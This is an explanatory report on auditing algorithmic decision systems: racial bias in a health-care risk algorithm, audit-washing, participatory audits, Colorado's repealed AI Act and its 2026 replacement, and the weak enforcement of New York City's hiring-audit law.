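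The critics' favourite example of a system with the wrong purpose comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that helps hospitals choose patients for extra support, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year. At the hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered others who scored above the 55th.

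The researchers had the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. Unusually, they also had the algorithm's inputs, the outcome it was built to predict, and the patients' later costs and medical records. They tested for *calibration*, which means that patients with the same score have the same average outcome, whatever their race:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white]

where R is the risk score, Y is the outcome and E is the average.

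Black and white patients with the same score had about the same care costs in the following year. At the median score, care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. An auditor who accepted the developer's choice of cost as the outcome would have found little wrong. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse diabetes and higher blood pressure.

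The algorithm did not use race. It predicted costs well, but cost was a poor measure of need, because the health system spent about $1,801 less per year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The algorithm therefore gave low scores to sick people who had received little care. All the patients had insurance, so the researchers suggest other explanations for the spending gap, including transport, the demands of work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors.

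The researchers estimated in two ways how much a better measure would help. In a simulation, they replaced healthier white patients in the automatic group with sicker Black patients from below the cutoff until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This well-known result describes an ideal score with no racial gap in health. The researchers also trained new models on the hospital's data. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the model predicted costs and 26.7% Black when it predicted active chronic conditions. This realistic change of target nearly doubled the Black share but left it well short of the ideal.

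Human oversight corrected very little. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The manufacturer repeated the work on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Together they then tried a prediction target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

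The critics are right that the fault lay in the system's purpose, and that a standard check for racial bias in predicting costs would have missed it. But Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault through an audit. They were outsiders with excellent access who used ordinary statistics and asked what the score was for. Their work shows that auditors can examine a system's purpose, but not that they often do.

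An auditor would find it harder to do the same with the hiring tool, because the hospital had medical records for all its patients, including those who got no extra help, whereas the grocery chain does not know how well the bookkeeper would have done the job. The repair was also narrower than some critics would like. A new target sends more help to sick Black patients, but it does not remove the reasons they had received less care.

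### Audit-washing

An audit may also make a harmful system harder to oppose. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022) describes *audit-washing*, in which a company uses an inadequate audit to claim that it complies with laws or norms. The term comes from "greenwashing", the use of trivial environmental gestures to improve a company's reputation.

The Fund gives an example from privacy. When the FTC settles a privacy case, it often requires the company to hire an outside assessor, who checks the company against its own goals instead of an independent standard. Google submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance, even though courts had ruled against it several times during the same period, including in cases suggesting that it had broken federal wiretapping laws.

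The Fund's main case study, Facebook's civil rights audit, is a less convincing example. Facebook commissioned the audit in 2018 from a team led by Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union. In their final report, in July 2020, the auditors called some of the company's decisions "significant setbacks for civil rights". Sheryl Sandberg, then chief operating officer, promised to adopt more, but not all, of the proposals. A report that critical does little to improve a company's reputation, and the problem was that nobody could make Facebook act on it.

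The Fund's remedy is to settle who conducts an audit, what it covers, why, and by which standards. This would expose a vague audit, but a company can still gain credibility from a rigorous audit of a narrow question. Geiger and colleagues discuss *Gender Shades*, in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. The programs were least accurate for women with darker skin. Two years later, a follow-up found no significant differences by gender or skin colour in those systems. But many critics objected to the police using facial recognition at all, and greater accuracy did not address that objection. The researchers themselves warned that people could abuse even flawless facial analysis, and the follow-up described its own accuracy test as a "low bar".

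### A test of power

In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) call a related problem *bias laundering*. Managers or officials make a political choice about what to predict, engineers turn it into a technical target, and auditors present it to the public with their approval, all of which can happen without anyone intending to deceive. In August 2026, Ragnedda and Ruiu proposed that every consequential audit should answer four questions.

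| Question | What the auditor would find out | Answer for the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Who defined the problem? | Who chose the goal, what alternatives they considered, and what would happen without automation | The vendor chose to predict past hiring decisions, and the chain chose to read only the top quarter |
| Who controls the system? | Who owns the data and model, and whether the customer can inspect the system or switch suppliers | The vendor and the maker of its language model |
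| Who gains, and who bears the errors? | How savings, burdens and mistakes fall on different people | Recruiters save time, and good applicants with career breaks lose their chance |
| Who can contest the decision? | Whether people can get information, reach a responsible human and obtain a timely remedy | In practice nobody, since applicants do not know about the score |

The first question would have drawn attention to the hospital algorithm's use of cost to measure need. Ragnedda and Ruiu open with that case, but they wrongly attribute the rise to 46.5% to replacing cost with a closer measure of need. The figure came from simulating an ideal score.

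They would add the test to existing procedures instead of creating a new regulator. Some of those procedures already contain parts of it. NIST's framework has organisations decide whether to go ahead with a system at all, and UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* includes the question of whether adopting AI is justified. The European Union's fundamental rights impact assessment is weaker on participation, since deployers are only encouraged to involve affected groups "where appropriate".

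None of the four questions has a standard for what counts as an acceptable answer. The vendor could truthfully report that it chose the goal, owns the model and offers no appeal, and the auditor would still need a rule about which of these is unacceptable. The last question is the easiest to turn into law. A legislature could give rejected applicants a right to human review, and an auditor could test whether the right works by requesting a review.

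### Audits led by the people affected

Ragnedda and Ruiu also want affected communities to influence a system's goals before anybody uses it. This seems uncommon. In the survey for *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025), 32% of respondents reported that their system affected people who did not use it, but only 11% involved such people. Respondents most often named developers, senior executives and in-house lawyers as the people who decided the extent of participation.

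In a *participatory audit*, the people affected by a system set the standards for judging it. Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026) tried this with search engines in *All Eyes on the Ranker*. They held three workshops with 21 people, mostly students and university staff, who searched a copy of Wikipedia with two ranking programs, one that matched keywords and one that used a neural network to rank pages by meaning.

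For the query "famous doctor", the neural network got a perfect score on a standard measure of relevance. The participants noticed that its results were mostly men and mostly European. They also raised problems that a relevance score cannot measure, such as repeatedly seeing Western sources, not knowing where the data came from, and having no way to report or correct a bad result.

The researchers then planted a fault by adding the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to one woman's biography, which moved it from 17th place into the top five results for the painkiller Tylenol. The participants accepted the list at first, and became suspicious only after the organisers repeatedly asked them to look more closely. They trusted the neural network because it had done well on the earlier query. An engineer comparing the page with the original would have spotted the change at once, so the workshops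 are better evidence for adding public participation to technical audits than for replacing the audits with it.

For *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) held four one-hour workshops with 22 public school teachers in Hawai'i, where the state requires schools to teach Hawaiian language and culture. The teachers discussed material that ChatGPT and Gemini had produced, including a maths puzzle about picking pineapples. Some teachers found the puzzle offensive because pineapple plantations played a part in the colonisation of Hawai'i, but an auditor from elsewhere might have seen it as a harmless local reference.

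The teachers described five kinds of misrepresentation:

- incorrect or invented facts
- superficial references to Hawaiian culture
- history told from a Western point of view
- pictures that left out the islands' ethnic diversity
- treatment of Hawaiian culture as a thing of the past

They also sketched auditing tools. One would show who wrote a source and who had taught that person. Traditional stories have several legitimate versions, so these teachers judged a source by its lineage. Other tools would show whose perspectives an answer included or let teachers and pupils flag problems. The study produced designs, so it does not measure how many errors such tools would catch.

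Neither study involved people who had been denied a job or a benefit by software. *Empowering Stakeholders with Participatory Auditing of Predictive AI* (Di Campli San Vito, Fringi, Johnston and colleagues, 2026) comes closer by including the perspectives of people about whom AI systems make decisions. In the University of Glasgow's *New research could empower non-experts to help create trustworthy AI applications*, Di Campli San Vito calls this kind of vetting "a potential new selling point for AI". That may persuade companies to pay for it, but it would also appeal to companies engaged in audit-washing.

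### Standards, comparison and enforcement

The usual objection to this argument is that a regulator could do little with it. If the law requires an audit, two auditors should reach the same verdict on the same tool, and a company should know in advance what would make it fail. Inspectors in Gujarat could measure the same chimney twice, but a repeated workshop can't be expected to give the same result, because the results depend heavily on who attends. Some of the teachers in Hawai'i saw no bias in the pineapple puzzle. The teachers also disagreed about who should govern an auditing tool. Some favoured state education officials, some wanted no government involvement, and others preferred to leave it to each school.

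Some evidence suggests that lay judgements are more consistent than this implies. In *Beyond Bias Detection*, Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) asked 110 people to evaluate descriptions of 13 government decision systems. Participants' risk ratings were in line with the severity that experts had assigned, and they applied their values fairly consistently across systems. But people who recognised bias did not always prioritise fixing it. A regulator also learns little from a public audit that only confirms what its experts already thought.

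A regulator could standardise the procedure instead of the verdict. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) would have auditors state which groups they need to involve, how often and why. An official could easily check this, but a company could comply by holding a meeting and ignoring what people said. Audit practitioners interviewed for *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024) worried about "participation washing". They wanted participants to receive fair pay and to help develop systems as well as audit them.

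Geiger and colleagues would reject the demand for a final verdict. They see an audit as part of a continuing public argument about an institution, and consider it successful if it raises questions the auditors had not planned to ask. This approach suits a debate about police surveillance, which may last for decades, but works less well for the bookkeeper, who needs somebody to read her application before the job goes to someone else.

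The two approaches can often be combined, with carers suggesting what to test and the university laboratory testing it. The health-care study shows how well the testing can work. Once the researchers had decided that health mattered more than cost, they could quantify the fault, and the manufacturer could check it on millions of other patients.

This division of labour works when the complaint is that a system has the wrong target or that auditors have overlooked a group, but not when people object to ranking applicants by software at all. They could accept every measurement and still object. A legislature could settle that dispute by banning the practice, or a union could bargain over it with the chain, but an auditor has no authority to do either.

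## The case against statutory duties and mandatory audits

In May 2024, Colorado became the first US state to enact a comprehensive law on AI. Under the law, companies could still use software to rank job applicants, but they had to take reasonable care that it did not discriminate. The law never took effect, and its 2026 replacement leaves out that duty.

Critics of the 2024 law argued that nobody could tell what reasonable care meant and that the paperwork would cost too much, especially for small firms. They also expected companies to treat people differently by race or sex to avoid liability for differences in outcomes between groups. Existing law already prohibits employers from discriminating against women, whether a recruiter or a program makes the decision, so the critics thought a separate duty for AI would add expense but little protection.

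### What the 2024 Act required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), usually called the Colorado AI Act, covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that make decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care, or are a substantial factor in making them. It required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of *algorithmic discrimination*. The Act defined this as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours people because of their age, race, sex, disability or another protected characteristic.

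As a deployer, the grocery chain would have had to:

- run a risk management programme and update it regularly
- complete an impact assessment of the hiring tool every year, and within 90 days of a substantial change
- check every year that the tool was not discriminating
- tell applicants about the tool before it helped to judge them
- give rejected applicants the principal reasons, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal, with human review if technically feasible
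- report any discrimination it discovered to the attorney general within 90 days

The vendor would have had to document how it tested the tool for discrimination, give the chain the information it needed for its impact assessment, and publish a summary on its website.

If the attorney general sued a company that had met the Act's specific requirements and any further rules, the court would presume that the company had used reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise (a *rebuttable presumption*). The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) lists "mandatory bias audits" among the Act's most onerous requirements, but the Act let a deployer do the yearly check itself.

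### From signature to repeal

Governor Jared Polis signed the Act on May 17, 2024, after it passed the House 41–22 and the Senate 28–7, according to The Sum & Substance's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. Polis objected that discrimination laws generally prohibit intentional conduct, while the Act regulated results "regardless of intent", as quoted in Kiowa County Press' *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations*. Within weeks, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, announced that they wanted to revise the law.

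Legislators found it easier to postpone the Act than to revise it. It was due to take effect on February 1, 2026. In May 2025 Polis and Weiser asked for a delay until January 2027, and in August Weiser, who would have had to enforce the Act, called it "really problematic". In a special session that month, legislators considered repealing most of it but only moved the date to June 30, 2026.

On April 9, 2026, xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, sued to block the Act. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), xAI argued that Grok is a high-risk system because customers use it for consequential decisions, such as screening CVs. The company claimed that the Act was unconstitutionally vague, denied people equal protection, regulated business outside Colorado, and violated free speech by forcing Grok's answers to conform to the state's views. The Cato Institute (2026),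 a libertarian think tank, pointed out that the US Supreme Court had already ruled against Colorado in three major speech cases. The speech claim is more persuasive for a chatbot's answers about history than for a score that decides whose application a recruiter reads.

The US Justice Department moved to join the suit on April 24. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that the department had never before intervened in a case against a state's AI regulations.

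Three days later, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung paused the case at the joint request of xAI, the Justice Department and Weiser, without deciding whether the Act was constitutional. Colorado could not investigate or penalise anything companies did until 14 days after a ruling on an injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction (2)* (2026). xAI had not yet asked for that injunction, but HR Dive (2026) reports that it would do so, or amend its complaint, within 28 days of Colorado adopting new rules or a new law.

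Colorado then dropped the duty of care before any court had ruled on the objections to it. Senators introduced the replacement bill, SB 26-189, on May 1, and Polis signed it on May 14, according to the bill's official record, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Rodriguez sponsored this bill too, and it passed 34–1 in the Senate and 57–6 in the House. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group that regretted the loss of the original protections, expected the change to make some or all of xAI's claims moot (*Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, 2026).

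### The vagueness objection

An American law is unconstitutionally vague if an ordinary person cannot tell what it forbids, or if it gives officials so little guidance that they can enforce it arbitrarily. Courts apply this test more strictly when a law affects speech. xAI complained that the Act did not define "reasonable care". The company also asked whether a single consumer's complaint could be a "credible report" of discrimination, and whether "historical discrimination" included the treatment of 19th-century Irish and Italian immigrants. It added that almost any use of AI in a decision could count as a "substantial factor", and that the attorney general would both write the rules and choose whom to sue.

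The complaint about "reasonable care" is the weakest of these. It is the ordinary standard in negligence law, and people have followed it for generations without a statutory definition. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), the Supreme Court upheld criminal penalties under an antitrust law even though guilt depended on whether a restraint of trade was "undue". Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that the law often punishes people for misjudging a question of degree. Colorado's Act carried only civil penalties, and its presumption gave cautious companies a list of steps to take.

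Defenders of care standards also say that vagueness shrinks as courts decide cases. This argument fits negligence better than Colorado's Act, which only the attorney general could have enforced. Many injured people bring negligence suits, and judges publish their reasoning. Companies often settle with a regulator before a court rules, as Rite Aid did with the FTC. Colorado's companies would have depended mostly on Weiser's rules for guidance, and those rules did not exist when xAI sued.

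The law that replaced the 2024 Act dropped its duty of care but still uses vague terms. It requires human review "to the extent commercially reasonable" and covers tools that "materially influence" a decision. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) describes its definitions as a complex web and says regulations or lawsuits may have to clarify their scope. An objection to the 2024 Act based only on its vague terms would also apply to the new law.

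### Cost and small firms

Critics of the Act were confident that compliance would be expensive but less precise about how much it would cost. xAI, for example, predicted that retraining Grok would take significant investment but gave no figure.

When the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, it estimated that an average high-risk system would cost about €170,000. Meeting the requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000 and verifying compliance another €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of €9,000 to €14,500, or roughly 5% to 9% of the system's cost. The user would also spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. These were forecasts by the law's own sponsor, and Europe's rules differ from Colorado's, so the figures are only a rough guide.

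A vendor with many customers could probably bear costs of this size. Small users have more reason to worry because some of the work stays the same however many people they hire. If oversight costs €6,500 a year, a chain that fills 500 jobs pays €13 per job and a shop that fills five pays €1,300. The real gap would be smaller because reviewing more applications takes more time.

Colorado's legislators anticipated this objection and exempted deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees from the 2024 Act's requirements for a risk programme, an impact assessment and a public statement, although not from its duty of care. To qualify, a firm had to use the tool as its developer intended, avoid training it on the firm's own data, and pass on any impact assessment the developer had supplied. To address the common complaint about a "patchwork" of state laws, the Act also let companies use an assessment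 written for another law if it was reasonably similar to the one Colorado required.

The new law has no exemption for small deployers, as Alston & Bird note. It requires much less work than the old one, but a shop that fills five jobs will have to notify applicants and offer them a review, just as a chain will.

Whether an assessment is worth its cost depends on what it finds. In the earlier Hand formula example, the vendor's tool cost applicants $500,000 a year in lost chances, so even a €14,500 assessment would be cheap if it found the fault. But Colorado's assessment dealt with unlawful discrimination, and the chain could have completed it without considering career breaks. Opponents of mandatory audits can add that few auditors in the 2022 survey used a standardised framework, so a legal mandate may force companies to pay for bad audits.

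### The equal-treatment objection

The objection about equal treatment would remain even if compliance were clear and free. Suppose 800 white and 200 Black people apply for jobs through a tool that advances the top-scoring quarter, and that this group includes 220 white and 30 Black applicants. The selection rates are 27.5% and 15%, and the impact ratio is about 0.55. To reach a ratio of 0.8 with the same 250 places, the tool would have to advance about 42 Black and 208 white applicants.

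The vendor could do this quickly by lowering the cutoff for Black applicants, but twelve white applicants would lose their places because of their race. The federal Civil Rights Act of 1991 already forbids employers to use different cutoffs by race in hiring tests. Critics of the Colorado Act feared that penalties for unequal results would lead developers to make the same adjustment less openly, inside the model.

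New Haven faced a similar temptation in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city had discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates and it feared a lawsuit. The Supreme Court held that this was itself unlawful discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have been illegal. But the Court also accepted that an employer may consider how to give people of every race a fair chance while designing a test.

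That distinction answers much of the objection. A vendor that stops its tool from penalising employment gaps changes the rule for everyone, even if it did so after noticing a difference between men and women, whereas one that sets separate cutoffs judges people by their group. The Colorado Act didn't require separate cutoffs, and it covered only "unlawful" impact, which suggests an employer could still have justified a difference by showing that its test was necessary for the job. A nervous company might equalise its results anyway, but it would risk a lawsuit from the people it rejected.

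The critics had a stronger objection to one of the Act's exemptions. The definition of algorithmic discrimination excluded using a system solely to expand a pool of applicants or customers "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". In its press release on the suit, the Justice Department (2026) objected that Colorado was making companies prevent unintentional differences while excusing some deliberate discrimination. xAI argued that a developer could escape the Act by redesigning its model to increase diversity. This reads the exemption too broadly, because encouraging more people to apply is different from choosing among them by race. Still, courts apply their strictest test when a law favours racial preferences. Colorado could have deleted the exemption and kept the duty of care.

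### The federal retreat from disparate impact

xAI also called the Act unnecessary because other statutes covered the same ground. The complaint is inconsistent about what those statutes do. In one passage they prohibit "discriminatory outcomes", and in another they prohibit "intentional discrimination". A hiring tool can produce the first without the second, and the federal government has largely stopped pursuing such cases.

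In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies, by executive order, to give disparate impact enforcement the lowest possible priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which investigates complaints of job discrimination, then gave its staff until the end of September to close complaints based only on disparate impact. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its rules against disparate impact by organisations that receive federal funds.

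Rejected applicants can still sue over disparate impact because Congress has not changed the employment statute, but they can no longer expect the Commission to gather the evidence for them. The argument that existing law was enough was therefore weaker by the time Colorado accepted it.

The federal government has also pressured states directly. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and criticised Colorado's Act by name. Weiser promised to sue if the federal government withheld money because of the Act. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) describes the Justice Department's intervention as the first federal move to invalidate a state AI law under that order. In March 2026 the White House proposed a uniform national framework for Congress to adopt.

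An executive order cannot repeal a state law, however. The US Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and Illinois and California passed their audit laws in 2026. Federal pressure may have hastened the change in Colorado, but Polis and Weiser had been asking for changes long before the Justice Department got involved.

### The old law and the new one

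The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaces most of the duties to look for discrimination with duties to inform the people affected. It applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027.

| | 2024 Act | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, with a presumption for companies that complied | None |
| Risk programme, impact assessment and yearly check | Required of most deployers | None |
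| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | None |
| Developer's documents | Uses, limitations, training data, and tests for discrimination | Uses, limitations, training data, and instructions for human review |
| Notice before a decision | Required | Required, but a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation after a rejection | The principal reasons, and how the system contributed | A description of the decision and the system's role, within 30 days |
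| Correction | Incorrect personal data | Incorrect personal data, but not scores or predictions |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, to the extent commercially reasonable |
| Records | Impact assessments, for three years after the system's last use | Proof of compliance, for at least three years |
| Fault in discrimination suits | Not addressed | Divided between developer and deployer |
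| Enforcement | Attorney general only, with a defence for companies that found and cured a violation and followed a recognised framework | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to cure a violation |

The provision on human review could help the bookkeeper, because someone at the chain would finally have to read her application. The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision and must look at the original evidence rather than simply defer to the tool. But the explanation may arrive 30 days after the decision, when another applicant may already have started work.

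She would also learn less about why she was rejected. The 2024 Act entitled her to the principal reasons, which might have included the career break. Under the new law, the chain must describe what part the tool played. If she asks, it must also name the tool and its developer and list the kinds of personal data used, but it doesn't have to tell her that the break lowered her score. The right to correct data wouldn't help her, because her employment dates are accurate. The attorney general must adopt rules by January 1, 2027 to clarify what these explanations should contain.

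The rules on fault improve on the 2024 Act, which did not divide responsibility among several companies. If the bookkeeper sued for discrimination under existing state law, the court would divide fault between the vendor and the chain. The law probably would not cover the company that developed the language model, because the vendor had turned a general-purpose model into a hiring tool.

To bring that suit, however, she would need to know how the tool treated other people. This is the main weakness of replacing group-level checks with individual explanations. In the example, 170 of the 200 Black applicants miss the top quarter. The chain could send an accurate letter to every applicant it rejected, and none of them could tell, without comparing the groups' results, that the tool had advanced 27.5% of white applicants and 15% of Black ones. The 2024 Act made the chain check for discrimination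 every year and let the attorney general demand its impact assessment, but the new law doesn't require anyone to calculate a selection rate.

Supporters of the new law could fairly reply that the old one would not have saved the bookkeeper. The chain would have written its own assessment and kept it out of public records, and career breaks were not a protected characteristic. Comparing men and women would have produced a reassuring ratio of 0.92. But even a routine comparison by race would have shown one of 0.55.

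The new law also depends on an attorney general with few resources. The legislature gave Colorado's Department of Law an extra $46,190 for the 2026–27 financial year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee's time. From January 2028, the attorney general must report to legislators each year on how many developers and deployers the state has sued and how many it has given time to cure a violation.

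## Why audits and duties of care remain rare

Colorado repealed its duty of care before it took effect, so nobody knows how many companies would have complied. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which requires employers to commission and publish bias audits of their hiring tools. Researchers who searched for these audits found very few, which suggests that the lack of a legal requirement is not the only reason audits are rare.

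### What Local Law 144 requires

The law took effect on January 1, 2023, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, or DCWP, began enforcing it on July 5. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to hire or promote people in the city must:

- have an independent auditor test the tool no more than a year before using it
- publish a summary of the results on its website
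- tell candidates that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses

The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although other discrimination laws would still apply. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, and applicants have no right to sue under the law. Applicants may ask for a different kind of assessment, but the employer can usually refuse.

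These duties fall on employers, although most lease their tools from vendors. The city has power over employers within its limits but not over software companies based elsewhere. If the grocery chain were in New York, the chain, rather than the vendor, would have to find an auditor.

New York City's AI hiring law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human discretion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), DCWP's rules treat a tool this way only when the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means.

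The chain's recruiters read only the top-scoring quarter of applications, so its tool is probably covered. If the chain instead ranked applicants by a total that gave equal weight to the tool's score, years of experience and distance from the store, the score would no longer outweigh any other criterion, and the chain could conclude that the law did not apply. A low score could still push the bookkeeper out of the top quarter. A rival chain that used the same software but gave the score half of the total weight would need an audit.

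A recruiter's involvement does not exempt a hiring tool from the law if the tool's score counts for more than any other factor. This is stricter than the journalist Hilke Schellmann's account in Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024), in which companies can escape the law by claiming some human involvement. But the employer decides how much the score counts, and no outsider can formally challenge its conclusion about whether the law applies.

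### Null compliance

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers for audits, as a job seeker might. The students searched in October and November 2023 and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers confirmed that 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

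It would be easy to conclude that the other 95% were breaking the law. Wright and colleagues refuse to do so, because an employer without a visible audit might:

- use no automated hiring tool
- use one but not know about the law
- have decided that its tool is not covered
- still be looking for an auditor
- have an audit and be keeping it private to avoid legal trouble
- have posted the audit where the students did not find it

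Applicants may also receive notices by email or post, which the students could not see because they did not apply for jobs. Wright and colleagues introduced the term *null compliance* for this uncertainty.

The students' search can't establish the compliance rate because the number of employers covered by the law is unknown. Suppose the law covered all 18 employers that posted audits. The search results are consistent with it covering only two others, which would make the compliance rate 90%, or 282 others, which would make it 6%.

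Employers' answers did not settle the matter. Consumer Reports, an advocacy group, wrote to the employers for the researchers and received 26 replies. In 23 of them, the employer said the law did not apply. One employer said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. Another had posted an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that its tool was not covered. Even a posted audit, then, does not prove that an employer thinks it had to publish one.

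The students searched only a few months after enforcement began, and their sample leaned towards employers that hire Cornell graduates. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched much longer and more widely. By early November 2024 they had found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500. They contrast this with an industry report that more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant tracking software. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because such software does not necessarily score applicants, and the law covers only jobs connected with New York City.

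The search took the six researchers hundreds of hours. They know of no public register of audits kept by the city, and some employers or auditors erased an old audit by posting a new one at the same web address. Any count is therefore a minimum, but audits this hard to find are of little use to job applicants.

### Enforcement in New York

DCWP has relied mainly on complaints, and it has received hardly any. It told Columbia News Service in September 2024 that there had been none. The blog post *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* puts the total at two in two years. The low number of complaints is weak evidence that employers are obeying the law. An employer that skips the required audit may also fail to notify applicants, in which case the people with reason to complain do not know that a tool was used to assess them.

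Those who do know may have trouble reporting it. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's office published an audit of DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025. Its auditors made 12 test calls to 311, the city's public helpline, and only three reached DCWP, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

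The state auditors also repeated DCWP's review of 32 companies. DCWP had found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 possible violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. The 17 are unconfirmed, but the difference suggests that DCWP had checked very little.

The 32 companies in the review came from lists compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, and all had published audits. The review therefore covered only employers that had at least tried to comply, and could not have identified any that had published nothing.

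Vilda Vera Mayuga, then commissioner of DCWP, told the City Council in June 2025 that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), she described an "education-first approach". DCWP had arranged for technical advice from the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, but Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) notes that the agency did not consistently ask for that advice when deciding whether a tool was covered.

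Sources disagree about whether DCWP may look for violations that nobody has reported. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to investigate proactively, but Timko and Schmidt report that state auditors think it may enforce the law proactively. The auditors are probably right, since DCWP told them it lacked the resources and did not claim to lack the power.

DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer complaint forms, better training and closer reviews of posted audits. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violators without complaints, or to investigate all the possible violations the state auditors identified. The promised changes should help applicants who complain, but DCWP rejected the recommendations most likely to expose employers that have told applicants nothing.

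Sam Levine, who led the FTC's consumer protection bureau when it charged Rite Aid over facial recognition, became DCWP commissioner in January 2026. In April, Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) described a settlement of more than $5 million with food delivery platforms and a judgment imposing over $2.2 million in penalties on an employment agency, but no case under Local Law 144. In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reported that DCWP had gained money, staff and a research division, and that algorithmic decisions were among its concerns. Employers deciding whether to publish an audit now have more reason to worry about city enforcement than they did in 2024.

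### The risk of publishing an audit

An employer's lawyers may advise against publishing an impact ratio below 0.8, because a rejected applicant could use it as evidence in a discrimination suit. Even a ratio above 0.8 is not a guaranteed defence, and no federal agency has promised to protect employers that publish because a city requires it.

An employer that cares only about its costs will commission and publish an audit if

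p × F > A + q × L

where p is the probability that the city will fine it for not doing so, F is the fine, A is the price of the audit, q is the extra probability of a lawsuit if it publishes, and L is the cost of that lawsuit.

At $1,500 a day, one violation lasting a year costs $547,500. Suppose an audit costs $10,000 and publishing a bad result raises the probability of a $2 million lawsuit by two percentage points. The expected cost of auditing and publishing is then $50,000, and the employer will publish only if it expects at least a 9% chance of the full fine. If it has already paid for the audit, the threshold is still about 7%. Publishing a good result might raise the risk of a lawsuit by only 0.2 percentage points, which would put the threshold under 3%. Weak enforcement is therefore more likely to keep bad results private than good ones.

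Wright and colleagues argue that lawsuits can cost employers far more than New York City's fines. Class actions can, but one settlement they cite was smaller than the city's maximum yearly fine for one violation. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a federal suit over software that rejected older applicants. The city's fines are therefore not trivial on paper, and employers can discount them mainly because the city rarely imposes them.

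There is direct evidence that some employers withhold audits. In a companion study to *Null Compliance*, several auditors told Lara Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for audits of covered tools and then declined to post them. Another employer posted an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups and later removed it. It may have feared a lawsuit or stopped using the tool in New York. These cases do not show how many employers withhold audits.

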